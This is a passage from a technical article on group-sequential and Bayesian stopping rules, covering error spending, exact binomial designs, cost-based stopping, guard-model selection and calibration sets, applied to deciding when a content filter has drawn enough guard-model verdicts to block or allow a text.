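Medical statisticians developed most group-sequential designs for trials in which a committee reviews the data a few times. The standard boundaries apply to a z-score, which measures how far the result is from what the null hypothesis predicts, in standard deviations. After u flags in n verdicts, the z-score for the hypothesis that the text is harmless is

Z = (u − n · p₀) / √(n · p₀ · (1 − p₀)).

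If the text is harmless and n is large, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. In a single test, Z exceeds 1.96 by chance about 2.5% of the time. A test with several looks needs higher boundaries to keep the same error rate.

Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 to use the same boundary c at every look. For K equally spaced looks, c is the number for which

P(Z₁ ≥ c or Z₂ ≥ c or … or Z_K ≥ c) = α.

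In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls with each look. At look k it is a/√k, where the constant a is chosen so that the total probability of a false rejection is again α.

Both designs need equally spaced looks and a number of looks fixed in advance. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed these requirements in 1983 by specifying how much of the permitted error the test may use up by each point. Let t be the fraction of the planned maximum sample collected so far. A spending function α*(t) rises from 0 at t = 0 to α at t = 1. At each look, the analyst sets the boundary so that the total probability of a false rejection up to that point equals α*(t). Lecture notes from the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023) give the two most common choices. One resembles Pocock's design,

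α*(t) = α · ln(1 + (e − 1) · t),

and the other resembles O'Brien and Fleming's,

α*(t) = 2 · (1 − Φ(z/√t)),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2.

The table gives the values for five equally spaced looks and α = 2.5%. The last two columns show the total error that each spending function permits by each look.

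| Look | Pocock boundary | O'Brien–Fleming boundary | Error used, Pocock type | Error used, O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 4.562 | 0.74% | 0.00005% |
| 2 | 2.413 | 3.226 | 1.31% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 2.413 | 2.634 | 1.77% | 0.38% |
| 4 | 2.413 | 2.281 | 2.16% | 1.22% |
| 5 | 2.413 | 2.040 | 2.50% | 2.50% |

The University of Washington notes favour the O'Brien–Fleming type. In their example, a trial without interim looks needs 165 patients per group. Four looks raise this to 168 with O'Brien–Fleming spending and to 195 with Pocock spending. The notes add that Pocock recommended against his own procedure.

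In *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026) calculated the boundaries that minimize the expected sample size when the alternative hypothesis is true. They found that the best design typically uses much of its permitted error early. Their designs needed 5–10% fewer observations on average than Pocock's and Lan and DeMets's, and 25–35% fewer than O'Brien and Fleming's.

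The two recommendations differ because O'Brien and Fleming's design keeps the maximum sample small, while Ham and colleagues minimize the average. Early trial results may also be less reliable, since staff may still be learning the protocol. A filter's first three verdicts are as good as its last three, and its users benefit from a short average wait, so spending more of the allowed error early suits it better. With O'Brien–Fleming spending and α = 1%, a first batch of three out of seven verdicts could use an error of only 0.008%. The filter could not block a text even after three straight flags, because a harmless text produces them 0.1% of the time.

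### Why the standard boundaries fail for a few verdicts

The critical values in the table assume that Z is approximately normal, which is a poor assumption for three to ten yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a filter draws up to ten verdicts in five batches of two and applies the five-look boundaries to the harmless text, with p₀ = 0.1. Both boundaries should limit false blocks to 2.5%, but the actual rates are 7.1% with Pocock's and 7.0% with O'Brien and Fleming's.

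The number of flags can take only a few values, and its distribution is lopsided when flags are rare. For example, two flags in four verdicts give a z-score of 2.67, above Pocock's boundary. A normal variable exceeds 2.67 only 0.4% of the time, but the harmless text gets at least two flags in four verdicts 5.2% of the time.

For small samples, the University of Washington notes suggest converting each boundary to a p-value cutoff and calculating the observed p-value from a more accurate distribution. Pocock's five-look boundary corresponds to a p-value of 0.0079. With exact binomial p-values, false blocks in the ten-verdict example fall to 0.8%. This is within the limit but less than a third of the allowed error, so the filter misses more harmful texts than necessary.

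The problem also affects somewhat larger samples. *Group sequential hypothesis tests with variable group sizes* (Novikov, 2022) compares its designs with four of Thomas Fleming's published plans for small cancer trials, which used roughly 20 to 35 patients on average. Two of the four plans had false-positive rates of 6.3% and 5.7%, above the nominal 5%.

The standard boundaries are better suited to evaluating a model on a large benchmark. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald et al., 2026) uses Pocock spending for this, starting with 600 test items and adding 100 at a time. Stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points cut evaluation cost by 80% across 206 models. The method assumes independent observations, an approximately normal statistic and a number of looks fixed in advance. The normality assumption is reasonable with hundreds of items.

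### Calculating an exact design

With so few verdicts, an operator can skip the approximation and calculate the error rates directly:

1. Choose the batch sizes and, for each round, the numbers of flags that lead to a block or an allow.
2. Calculate the binomial probability of each number of flags in the first batch, once for the harmless text and once for the harmful one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the outcomes that end the test, keeping blocks and allows separate.
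4. For each outcome that continues, multiply its probability by the binomial probabilities for the next batch, and repeat step 3.
5. Discard every design that fails either error target, and choose the cheapest of the rest.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes a similar calculation for a trial with yes/no outcomes and four looks at the data. The calculation adds up binomial probabilities and searches numerically for suitable cut-offs. Ham and colleagues note that for such outcomes the search reduces to a finite linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

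In the running example, this calculation shows that a batch of four verdicts followed, if needed, by a batch of three is a better design than three then four. The filter draws four verdicts at once, allows the text if at most one is a flag, and blocks it if at least three are. If exactly two are flags, the filter draws three more verdicts and blocks the text if at least four of the seven are flags.

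| Design | False blocks | Misses | Verdicts, harmless | Verdicts, harmful | Rounds, harmless | Rounds, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, then four | 0.33% | 3.6% | 4.08 | 4.92 | 1.27 | 1.48 |
| Four, then three | 0.51% | 4.3% | 4.15 | 4.46 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

The new design needs a second round for only 5% of harmless texts and 15% of harmful ones, with almost no increase in verdicts. Its error rates are higher but still meet both targets. In the new design, 73% of false blocks happen in the first round, compared with 30% in the three-then-four design, which fits the finding by Ham and colleagues that good designs use their permitted error early.

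Novikov's method can also choose the size of the next batch based on the verdicts so far. It works backwards from the last permitted batch and, at each point, compares the cost of stopping with the cost of drawing a batch of each possible size. One example distinguishes a probability of 0.52 from one of 0.48 with 5% error rates, at a cost of 1,000 per batch and 10 per observation.

| Plan | Average batches | Average observations | Average cost |
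|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier sequential plan | 9.3 | 892 | 18,254 |
| One fixed sample | 1 | 1,691 | 17,910 |
| Novikov's plan | 2.07 | 944 | 11,510 |

The earlier plan used the fewest observations but cost more than taking the whole sample at once, because it needed so many batches. Novikov's plan used 6% more observations than the earlier one but cost 37% less.

### How many rounds a test needs

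Statistical theory also suggests that a few batches are enough. *3-stage and 4-stage tests with deterministic stage sizes and non-iid data* (2022) cites a result by Gary Lorden that a test with three well-chosen batches achieves the smallest possible expected sample size, under both hypotheses, as the target error rates approach zero. Two batches are enough only if the error targets and the two hypotheses satisfy a symmetry condition. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that the last batch of such a test becomes negligible compared with the total but remains necessary.

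This result applies to tests with very strict targets and large samples. In the running example, the two-batch designs use about 50% more verdicts on the harmless text than the SPRT, and a third batch could remove only part of that difference. There is little reason to add one, since 95% of harmless texts already finish after the first batch.

### MARS: stopping unfinished samples

Batch designs wait until every run they need has finished. The method in *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead stops runs partway through. It applies to hard mathematics questions, for which a system may sample 512 solutions in parallel and return the most common answer. Chen, Li and colleagues point out that deciding after each complete sample whether to draw another cannot shorten the wait when all samples start together.

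MARS pauses at regular checkpoints, gets the current answer from each unfinished solution, and then resumes it. It stops all the solutions once the leading answer is so far ahead that later changes of answer are unlikely to overturn it. For example, if the leading answer has 300 votes and its closest rival has 150, the lead is safe when only 20 solutions are unfinished, but it could be overturned when 400 are unfinished and many may still change.

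To measure this, MARS gives each unfinished solution j a probability q_j of changing its answer and assumes that any change helps the rival as much as possible. A solution that leaves the leader for the rival shifts the margin by two votes, and one that moves to the rival from a third answer shifts it by one. A solution that leaves the rival shifts the margin one vote in the leader's favour. The certified version stops when, for every rival,

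lead ≥ Σ q_j · c_j + √(2A · ln(N/δ)),

where c_j is 2, 1 or −1 in these three cases, N is the number of solutions, A is the number still unfinished and δ is the permitted risk. If the probabilities q_j are correct and the changes are independent, the early answer matches the answer of the full vote with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a guarantee of agreement with the full vote, which may itself be wrong.

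The experiments used a practical version without this guarantee. It estimates q_j from 16 solutions that run to completion, assumes changes are less harmful than in the worst case, and drops the square-root term. Chen and colleagues tested it with three models on three sets of 30 competition problems. It used 25–47% fewer tokens than a plain majority vote, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 percentage points. When added to DeepConf, which already discards low-confidence solutions, it saved a further 14–29% of tokens.

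A simpler rule, which stops once the majority has stayed the same for several checkpoints, did much worse, reducing a model's accuracy from 70% to 35% on one set of problems. On hard questions, many solutions begin with the same wrong answer and correct it later. In one case, 89% of them initially agreed on the wrong answer.

MARS would need changes to work for a guard model. With seven runs in progress and δ = 5%, the square-root term alone is 8.3 votes, so even a unanimous lead of seven would be too small for the certified version. The checkpoints in the experiments were 2,048 tokens apart, while the reasoning guard that Na timed writes about 238 tokens per verdict. Na also found that the verdict is usually settled before the reasoning begins, which suggests that a guard model's early answers would seldom change. If so, an operator would save more by leaving out the reasoning than by interrupting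 it.

### When the schedule changes

An exact design assumes that each batch has its planned size. But some runs fail or time out, and a busy server may have room for only two of the three planned runs.

Error spending can handle changes in batch size if they are unrelated to the verdicts. Suppose α = 1%, the plan allows seven verdicts, and only two of the first three arrive. The Pocock-type function permits an error of 0.40% at t = 2/7. A harmless text gets two straight flags 1% of the time, so the filter can't block yet. It draws the remaining five verdicts and blocks at four or more flags out of seven, which keeps false blocks at 0.27%. Had all three verdicts arrived, the function would have permitted 0.55%, enough to block on three flags. If interruptions are common, the operator can plan for them using *Optimal Group-Sequential Tests with Groups of Random Size* (2021), which derives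 the best stopping rules when each possible batch size has a known probability.

Error spending no longer guarantees the error limit if the operator uses the verdicts to decide when to look again or how many more to draw. A rule that fixes these choices in advance for every possible result, as Novikov's does, avoids the problem. Otherwise the operator needs an e-process, which is valid for batches of any size.

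In the running example, a likelihood-ratio test that blocks at 100 and allows at 1/20 makes the same decisions after three verdicts as the three-then-four design. After all seven verdicts, it blocks at five or more flags and allows at two or fewer. Three or four flags leave the text undecided, which happens to 2.2% of harmless texts and 12% of harmful ones. The operator can then draw another batch of any size or escalate the text.

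Neither method works if the verdict affects whether a run finishes. For example, if "safe" verdicts time out more often than flags, the verdicts that arrive will contain too many flags, and the filter will block too many harmless texts. The operator can repeat the failed runs with a longer time limit, or treat a timeout as a third possible verdict and measure how often it occurs on harmless and harmful texts.

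## Weighing the cost of another verdict against the cost of a mistake

All the tests so far take the error targets α and β as given. An operator with no firm reason to choose 1% or 5% can instead put a price on each kind of mistake and on each verdict, then sample for as long as the next verdict is worth its price. This takes four inputs:

- π, the probability that the text is harmful, given what the filter knows so far
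- L_B, the loss from a false block
- L_M, the loss from a miss
- c, the cost of one more verdict, including the cost of making the user wait

### When to act now

Blocking the text now costs (1 − π) · L_B on average, because the block is a mistake only if the text is harmless. Allowing it costs π · L_M. The filter should therefore block when

π > L_B / (L_B + L_M).

Suppose a false block costs $1 and a miss costs $20. The threshold is then 1/21, or 4.8%. If one text in 100 is harmful, a filter with no guard model should allow every text, for an average loss of 20 cents per text.

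Each verdict changes π through Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of harm by the likelihood ratio. In the running example, one flag multiplies the odds by 8, raising them from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of 7.5%. If the filter had to decide then, it should block the text, even though the text is still about 12 times as likely to be harmless as harmful.

### The value of one more verdict

The filter can also wait. Writing J(π) for the lowest average loss it can achieve from π onwards, and π′ for the probability after the next verdict,

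J(π) = min{ π · L_M, (1 − π) · L_B, c + E[J(π′)] }.

The three terms are the costs of allowing the text, blocking it and drawing another verdict. This is a Bellman equation, the basic tool of dynamic programming. If the number of verdicts is capped, an operator can solve it backwards, starting at the cap, where drawing again is no longer possible.

Take a cap of two verdicts and a cost of 3 cents each:

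1. After one flag, blocking costs 92.5 cents on average. A second verdict would let the filter allow the text if the answer is "safe", which cuts the loss to 39.2 cents plus 3 cents for the verdict. The filter should draw again.
2. After one "safe" verdict, the probability of harm is 0.22%, and allowing the text costs 4.5 cents. A flag would only raise the probability to 1.8%, which is still below the threshold, so a second verdict can't change the decision. The filter should stop.
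3. Before any verdict, allowing the text costs 20 cents. Drawing costs 3 cents, plus a 10.7% chance of the 42.2 cents from step 1 and an 89.3% chance of the 4.5 cents from step 2. The total is 11.5 cents, so the first verdict is worth buying.

The first verdict would be worth up to 10.7 cents here. Part of that value comes from showing which texts need a second verdict, so if the filter could draw only one, it would be worth up to 6.1 cents.

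The best rule depends heavily on the cost of a miss. The next table keeps the other figures the same.

| Loss per miss | Best rule with at most two verdicts | False blocks | Misses | Average verdicts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Allow without drawing | 0% | 100% | 0 | 5.0 cents |
| $20 | Draw again only after a flag; block on two flags | 1% | 36% | 1.11 | 11.5 cents |
| $60 | Draw once; block on a flag | 10% | 20% | 1 | 24.9 cents |
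| $100 | Draw again only after "safe"; block on any flag | 19% | 4% | 1.89 | 28.5 cents |

The guard model isn't worth running at $5, and at $60 it is best run exactly once. After a flag, a second verdict couldn't bring the probability of harm below the new 1.6% threshold, and after a "safe" verdict it would save less than a cent.

With a cap of three verdicts, the best rule at $60 becomes a two-out-of-three vote that stops once two verdicts agree, and the average loss falls to 15.6 cents. A filter that looked only one verdict ahead would miss this saving, because after a flag it takes two "safe" verdicts to change the decision.

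QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* gives a condition for when sampling is never worthwhile, whatever the prior. The cost of a draw must be at least as large as the biggest reduction in expected loss that a single draw can bring. For the running example this limit is

(p₁ − p₀) · L_B · L_M / (L_B + L_M),

which is 67 cents when a miss costs $20. A guard verdict usually costs far less than that, so for most operators the prior and the quality of the evidence matter more than the price.

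These calculations assume that every text in a class has the same flag probability. With the varying flag probabilities used earlier, a second verdict after a first flag would save 36 cents instead of 53, before subtracting the price of that verdict.

### The SPRT as a solution to the cost problem

With no cap on the number of verdicts and a constant cost for each, the best rule has two fixed thresholds on π. The filter allows the text if π is below the lower threshold, blocks it if π is above the upper one, and otherwise draws another verdict. The odds of harm are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so these are also fixed thresholds on the likelihood ratio, which makes the rule an SPRT. Conversely, Wald and Wolfowitz showed that every SPRT solves a problem of this kind for some choice of losses and costs, and derived the SPRT's optimality from that.

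The connection lets an operator check what a pair of error targets implies. In the running example, the SPRT blocks at a likelihood ratio of 95. With a prior of 1 in 100, this means a 49% probability of harm, so the filter could block a text that is slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful. At the same prior, the lower threshold means a probability of harm of about 1 in 2,000. With a prior of one half, the blocking threshold means a 99% probability of harm.

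QuantEcon also calculates how changing the costs affects the rule, using continuous data, a prior of one half and a loss of 25 for either error. Doubling the cost of a draw from 1.25 to 2.5 cuts the average number of draws from 3.34 to 1.49 and raises the expected loss from 7.56 to 10.42. Doubling the loss from a false positive instead lowers the false-positive rate from 17.6% to 7.0%, but raises the false-negative rate from 9.5% to 13.6%. The test also takes longer under both hypotheses, because evidence is more valuable.

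The thresholds stay fixed only if each verdict carries the same penalty. If users mind the third second of waiting more than the first, the penalty grows with each verdict, and the filter should stop on weaker evidence the longer it has been sampling.

### Whether Bayesian stopping needs a correction

Many Bayesians argue that their methods need no correction for repeated looks at the data. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, trace this idea to the stopping-rule principle, which George Barnard formulated in the late 1940s. It holds that conclusions should depend on the data and not on the rule for stopping sampling. In a well-known 1963 paper, Ward Edwards and colleagues wrote that it is "entirely appropriate to collect data until a point has been proven or ...".

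A stopping rule depends only on the verdicts, so once these are known, sampling was certain to stop where it did, whether the text is harmful or harmless. The rule therefore contributes a factor of 1 to the probability of the data under both hypotheses and does not change the odds of harm. Three flags in four verdicts give the same probability of harm whether the operator planned four verdicts or stopped there because the evidence looked strong.

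The odds also remain accurate on average. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder showed this in 2014 with 40,000 simulated experiments that each stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended at the same odds, the two hypotheses had produced the data in roughly that ratio.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, object that this check draws the true parameter values from the same prior that the analysis uses. Many analysts choose a prior for convenience and wouldn't bet on it. They also want to know how the method behaves at particular parameter values, and there the calibration can fail under optional stopping. Hendriksen and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the model, the prior and the purpose of the analysis.

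A filter's error rate on one kind of text can be much higher than its average. Under the earlier rule, which blocks after eight straight flags and escalates at the first disagreement, the filter blocked 0.5% of harmless texts on average. But if the guard model flags harmless crime stories 90% of the time, the same rule blocks 43% of them. Crime writers would have good reason to object to that rate, even though the Bayesian calculation is correct across all harmless texts.

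Minimizing the average loss also doesn't limit false blocks. Two of the rules in the table above block 10% and 19% of harmless texts because the loss penalizes misses so heavily. To keep the probability of a false block at or below α, an operator can also require the likelihood ratio to reach 1/α before blocking. By Ville's inequality, this limit holds for every harmless text whose flag probability is no higher than the assumed p₀.

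### Choosing which guard model to query next

An operator with several guard models also has to choose which one to run next. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification: Two LLMs are (Almost) All You Need* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for any yes/no question. Each model has a price per query, an average response time and two accuracy rates, one for when the true answer is yes and one for when it is no. Sampling stops when the probability of error falls below a set tolerance, and the aim is to reach that point at the lowest total cost of queries and waiting.

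They measure a model's usefulness by its information rate, the average amount each verdict moves the SPRT's score towards the true answer. This rate depends on which answer is true. The next table compares the guard model from the running example with a hypothetical, more sensitive one.

| Guard model | Flags harmful text | Flags harmless text | Information if harmful | Information if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
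| Running example | 80% | 10% | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| Sensitive | 99% | 40% | 0.86 | 2.09 |

The sensitive model is the better one for clearing harmless texts. It almost never labels a harmful text "safe", so a single "safe" verdict divides the odds of harm by 60. But it also flags many harmless texts, so its flags are weak evidence, and the other model is better for confirming harm.

Li and colleagues propose a policy that uses one specialist model for each answer, harmful or harmless. If the penalty for waiting is the same for every second, the specialist for an answer is the model with the lowest combined price and waiting penalty per unit of information. The filter queries the specialist for harmless texts while harm is less likely than not, and switches to the other specialist once harm becomes more likely. With a prior probability of harm of 1 in 100, the filter would start with the sensitive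 model, the specialist for harmless texts, and would usually not need the other.

The two-specialist policy isn't exactly optimal. Li and colleagues construct cases in which the best policy almost always uses every available model when one of the two answers is true. But as the error tolerance approaches zero, the ratio of the two-specialist policy's cost to the optimal cost approaches one, and with a linear waiting cost the difference stays bounded. Using a single model can cost much more. In one example, two models have equal prices and speeds, but each provides five times as much information under one answer as under the other. Using only one of them eventually costs three times as much as using both, or 13 times as much if the waiting penalty grows with the square of the delay.

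Li and colleagues also prove that the best plan with a fixed number of queries costs four times as much as the best sequential policy. This holds only when waiting costs nothing, and only in the limit where each model's accuracy approaches 50% and the error tolerance then approaches zero. A fixed plan needs enough queries to outweigh an unlucky run of answers, and it uses all of them every time. With models only slightly better than chance, that number is about four times the average length of a sequential test. Guard models are far more accurate, and in the running example the fixed vote uses 2.6 times as many verdicts as the SPRT on the harmless text and 1.8 times as many on the harmful one.

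To test the policy, they measured the accuracy, price and response time of 18 language models on µ-MATH, a set of 1,084 tasks in which the model judges whether a solution to a university-level mathematics problem is correct. They then simulated between 200,000 and 1,000,000 decisions per setting and compared the policy's cost with that of a near-exact solution of the Bellman equation that could use all 18 models. When the waiting penalty grew linearly with the delay, the gap was largest at an error tolerance of 10% and shrank to a few percent at stricter tolerances. The gap was generally larger when the penalty grew faster than the delay, partly because the near-exact solution left out random variation in response times.

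The simulation drew each answer at random according to the model's overall accuracy on correct or incorrect solutions, independently of earlier answers, rather than replaying the models' answers to particular problems. Every correct solution was therefore equally easy for a given model to judge, and repeating a query always added new evidence. Two models can do nearly as well as 18 if the independence assumption holds, but the simulation doesn't test that assumption. If repeated verdicts were as highly correlated as Zhang and Martinez found, a real system would fall well short of the strictest error tolerances in the simulation, which went as low as one in ten billion.

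The stopping condition also needs changing for a filter because it treats both errors as equally serious. With a prior of 1 in 100 and a tolerance of 1%, the policy allows every text without running a guard model. An operator would have to replace the single tolerance with separate thresholds based on the loss from each error.

### Rules borrowed from answer sampling

Most of the experimental work on Bayesian stopping concerns a language model's answers to questions. The best-known early rule is Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed as a cheaper alternative to self-consistency with 40 samples. It compares the leading answer with the runner-up and starts from a uniform prior, which treats every split between them as equally likely. If the two have appeared v₁ and v₂ times, the leader's true share p₁ follows a Beta(v₁ +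 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. As *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives, the probability that the leader is really ahead is

P(p₁ > 1/2) = 1 − I(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1),

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function evaluated at 1/2. Sampling stops when this probability exceeds 95%.

Across 17 reasoning and coding datasets and three models, the rule used 3.3 times fewer samples on average, and up to 7.9 times fewer, while average accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. The models date from 2023 or earlier, but the rule remains a common baseline.

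Applied to a guard model, the rule stops after four matching verdicts, or at six to one or eight to two. Its 95% threshold is a Bayesian probability that depends on the uniform prior. If the guard model flags a text exactly half the time, the rule declares an "unsafe" majority within ten verdicts 11% of the time, and a "safe" majority equally often. The uniform prior also fits guard models poorly, since their flag probabilities tend to be near 0 or 1. The rule also ignores the losses from each kind of mistake, so it requires the same evidence to allow a text as to block it.

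Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, replace the uniform prior with one learned from earlier questions. The prior describes how concentrated the answers usually are, without specifying which answer leads. With only two possible answers and a known share p₁ for the more common one, sampling stops when the leader is ahead by at least

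ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)),

rounded up, where δ is the permitted error. At δ = 5%, the required lead is two verdicts if the guard model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, three at 80% and eight at 60%.

For questions with many possible answers, one method tracks only the counts of the top two answers and the combined count of the rest, which is nearly as efficient as tracking every answer. In a simulation with eight possible answers and a 95% target, this method identified the most common answer 96.4% of the time and used 12.4 samples on average. Adaptive-Consistency used 24.6 samples and was right 99.5% of the time. With a 70% target, Adaptive-Consistency stopped after a single sample and was right only 50.4% of the time. Its stated confidence was therefore too low at the 95% target and too high at the 70% target.

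They also tested the method on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, learning the prior from 70% of the questions and testing on the rest. With a 99% target, the results were:

| Model | Samples, Adaptive-Consistency | Samples, learned prior | Most common answer found, learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 8.0 | 6.2 | 99.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 5.1 | 99.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 12.0 | 9.1 | 98.6% |

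The learned prior saved 23–32% of the samples, though LLaMA fell slightly short of the target. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs past data and has no guarantee if the prior is biased, and that the most common answer may be wrong.

*Dual-Dimensional Consistency* (2026) keeps the 95% rule but gives more weight to samples with better reasoning. The weighted totals are no longer counts of independent draws, so the 95% loses its exact meaning. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the cost-based approach. It scores each answer with a reward model, a separate model that rates quality, and solves a Bellman equation to decide whether a better answer is likely enough to justify another sample. With Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, it averaged 6.5 samples instead of 32, and accuracy fell from 55.2% to 54.0%. Its optimality proof assumes normally distributed scores,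 and it keeps only the best answer, whereas a filter has to combine all its verdicts.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's optstop, which applies Bayesian stopping to model evaluations. Optstop ends sampling once the estimated score is precise enough, which removed 57–97% of the planned trials in nine tests. It is slower to stop when a model almost never succeeds, because stopping early could miss a rare success. Its precision target applies to the score, so it doesn't limit how often a filter blocks safe content or lets harmful content through.

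A prior learned from past traffic can also lead a filter to stop too early on texts where the guard's verdicts vary. With a 95% target on CommonsenseQA, the method of Huang and colleagues stopped after one sample on every question for both Qwen and GPT-4o mini. It still met the target because a single answer matched the model's most common one 95.3% of the time for Qwen and 96.9% for GPT-4o mini. The errors fell on questions where the answers varied, and one sample could not reveal which questions those were. Guard verdicts are similarly stable on most texts, so a filter that aims only for 95% average agreement could stop after one verdict every time and never resample the texts where verdicts vary.

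## Setting thresholds from labelled examples

The thresholds in the running example depend on flag rates of 10% for harmless texts and 80% for harmful ones. An operator has to guess or measure these rates, and the error guarantee no longer holds if they are wrong. If the guard model flagged harmless texts 20% of the time, the unchanged SPRT would block 3.8% of them instead of 0.43%. If it flagged harmful texts only 70% of the time, the miss rate would rise from 4.4% to 11%.

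*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) shows how far measured values can be from assumed ones. Three models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) debated each question in rounds, and after every round a judge model scored their agreement from 0 to 1. An SPRT used the scores to decide when to stop, with both error targets at 5% and a cap of eight rounds. In simulations with assumed score distributions, debates on two benchmarks averaged 2.4 and 2.6 rounds. Changing the assumed parameters by 25% moved the average by about half a round, so the rule looked robust.

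Morandi then fitted the distributions to 40 labelled questions per benchmark, grouping debates by whether they ended in a right or wrong answer. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

| | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement score, right answers | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Average agreement score, wrong answers | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Most common outcome with the SPRT | 98% stop after one round | 99.5% reach the cap |
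| Model calls, SPRT | 4.1 | 32.0 |
| Model calls, five fixed rounds | 15 | 15 |
| Accuracy, SPRT | 97.0% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy, five fixed rounds | 99.0% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy, one vote without debate | 99.0% | 94.4% |

On MMLU the models agreed with each other whether or not they were right, so the scores provided almost no evidence and nearly every debate reached the cap. This used twice as many calls as a fixed debate. None of the accuracy differences is statistically significant, and a single vote with three calls did as well as any debate.

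The fitted distributions are uncertain because the small labelled sample is likely to contain few wrong answers. Among 40 questions, there would typically be at most one wrong answer on GSM8K, at 99% accuracy, and two or three on MMLU, at 94%. Even so, the sample showed before the full run that the MMLU scores could not justify stopping early. An operator can check a guard model in the same way, by running it several times on labelled texts and comparing how often it flags the harmful and the harmless ones.

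### Measuring the error rate of a whole rule

A calibration set is a collection of labelled texts, kept apart from the guard model's training data, that an operator uses to set thresholds. The simplest way to use one is to run the complete stopping rule on every harmless text in the set and count the false blocks. The texts must be independent of one another, but the verdicts on a single text need not be, because each text contributes only one outcome. Ten runs on each of 30 texts therefore count as 30 examples, not 300.

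The observed error rate needs to be below the target by a safety margin. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets and each time chose a threshold with an observed error rate of at most 5%. The true error rate was above 5% about half the time.

The binomial distribution gives the size of the margin. If a rule's true false-block rate is above α, the probability of seeing at most m false blocks among n harmless texts is less than

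Σ C(n, j) · α^j · (1 − α)^(n−j), for j from 0 to m.

The operator accepts the rule only if this sum is at most δ, the permitted chance of approving a rule that fails the target. With no false blocks at all, the sum is (1 − α)^n, so the smallest usable calibration set has

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

harmless texts, rounded up. For a 1% false-block rate at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is 299 texts. For a rate of 0.1% it is 2,995. The same formula applied to harmful texts gives 59 for a 5% miss rate.

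The minimum of 299 harmless texts is rarely enough in practice, because a single false block then rules out approval. The SPRT in the running example wrongly blocks 0.43% of harmless texts, which is well within its target, but it would still block at least one of the 299 texts 72% of the time. With 1,000 texts, the operator can allow up to four false blocks, and the SPRT passes 57% of the time. With 2,000 texts, the limit is 12 and it passes about 90% of the time.

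An operator who tries several rules on the same texts and keeps the best one needs a further correction, since one of them may have passed by luck. The same problem arises in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), where a judge model answers directly when confident, searches the web when not, and abstains if still uncertain. Calibrating it means searching many pairs of values for its two confidence thresholds, and a conservative version of the method divides δ by the number of pairs. For 100 candidate rules and a 1% target, this would raise the minimum from 299 harmless texts to 757. The operator could instead choose a rule on one half of the texts and test only that rule on the other half.

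When no candidate threshold passes, *ShiftGuard* (2026), which sets thresholds for image classifiers, returns "not certified" and accepts no images. A filter with no passing threshold could escalate the texts it would otherwise have blocked.

The target determines whether the calibration set needs the same mix of harmful and harmless texts as live traffic. The false-block rate is measured only on harmless texts and the miss rate only on harmful ones, so for these targets the set can contain a far larger share of harmful texts than traffic does. Badshah and colleagues instead limit the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, and that limit is valid only if the calibration set has the same mix as the traffic.

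### The e-valuator

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, calibrate a threshold for the likelihood ratio instead of testing a finished rule. In their application, an AI agent works through a task while a second model, the verifier, scores each step. The null hypothesis is that the agent will succeed, and a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. For a guard model, harmless texts take the place of successful runs:

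1. Run the guard model up to the cap on every labelled text, and split the texts at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a classifier for each number of verdicts t, which estimates the probability of harm from the first t verdicts s₁, …, s_t. Remove the effect of the mix of texts to get an estimated likelihood ratio, M_t = [P(harmful | s₁, …, s_t) / P(harmless | s₁, …, s_t)] · [P(harmless) / P(harmful)].
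3. On the second half, calculate M_t after every verdict for each harmless text, and keep only the maximum.
4. Sort these n maxima from smallest to largest and use the k-th as the threshold. Here k is the smallest number such that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1 − α reaches k or more with probability at most δ.
5. In live use, block a text as soon as M_t exceeds the threshold.

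Taking the maximum accounts for repeated looks, because the filter blocks a harmless text at some point only if the text's maximum exceeds the threshold. One number per text therefore covers every verdict at which the filter might have stopped.

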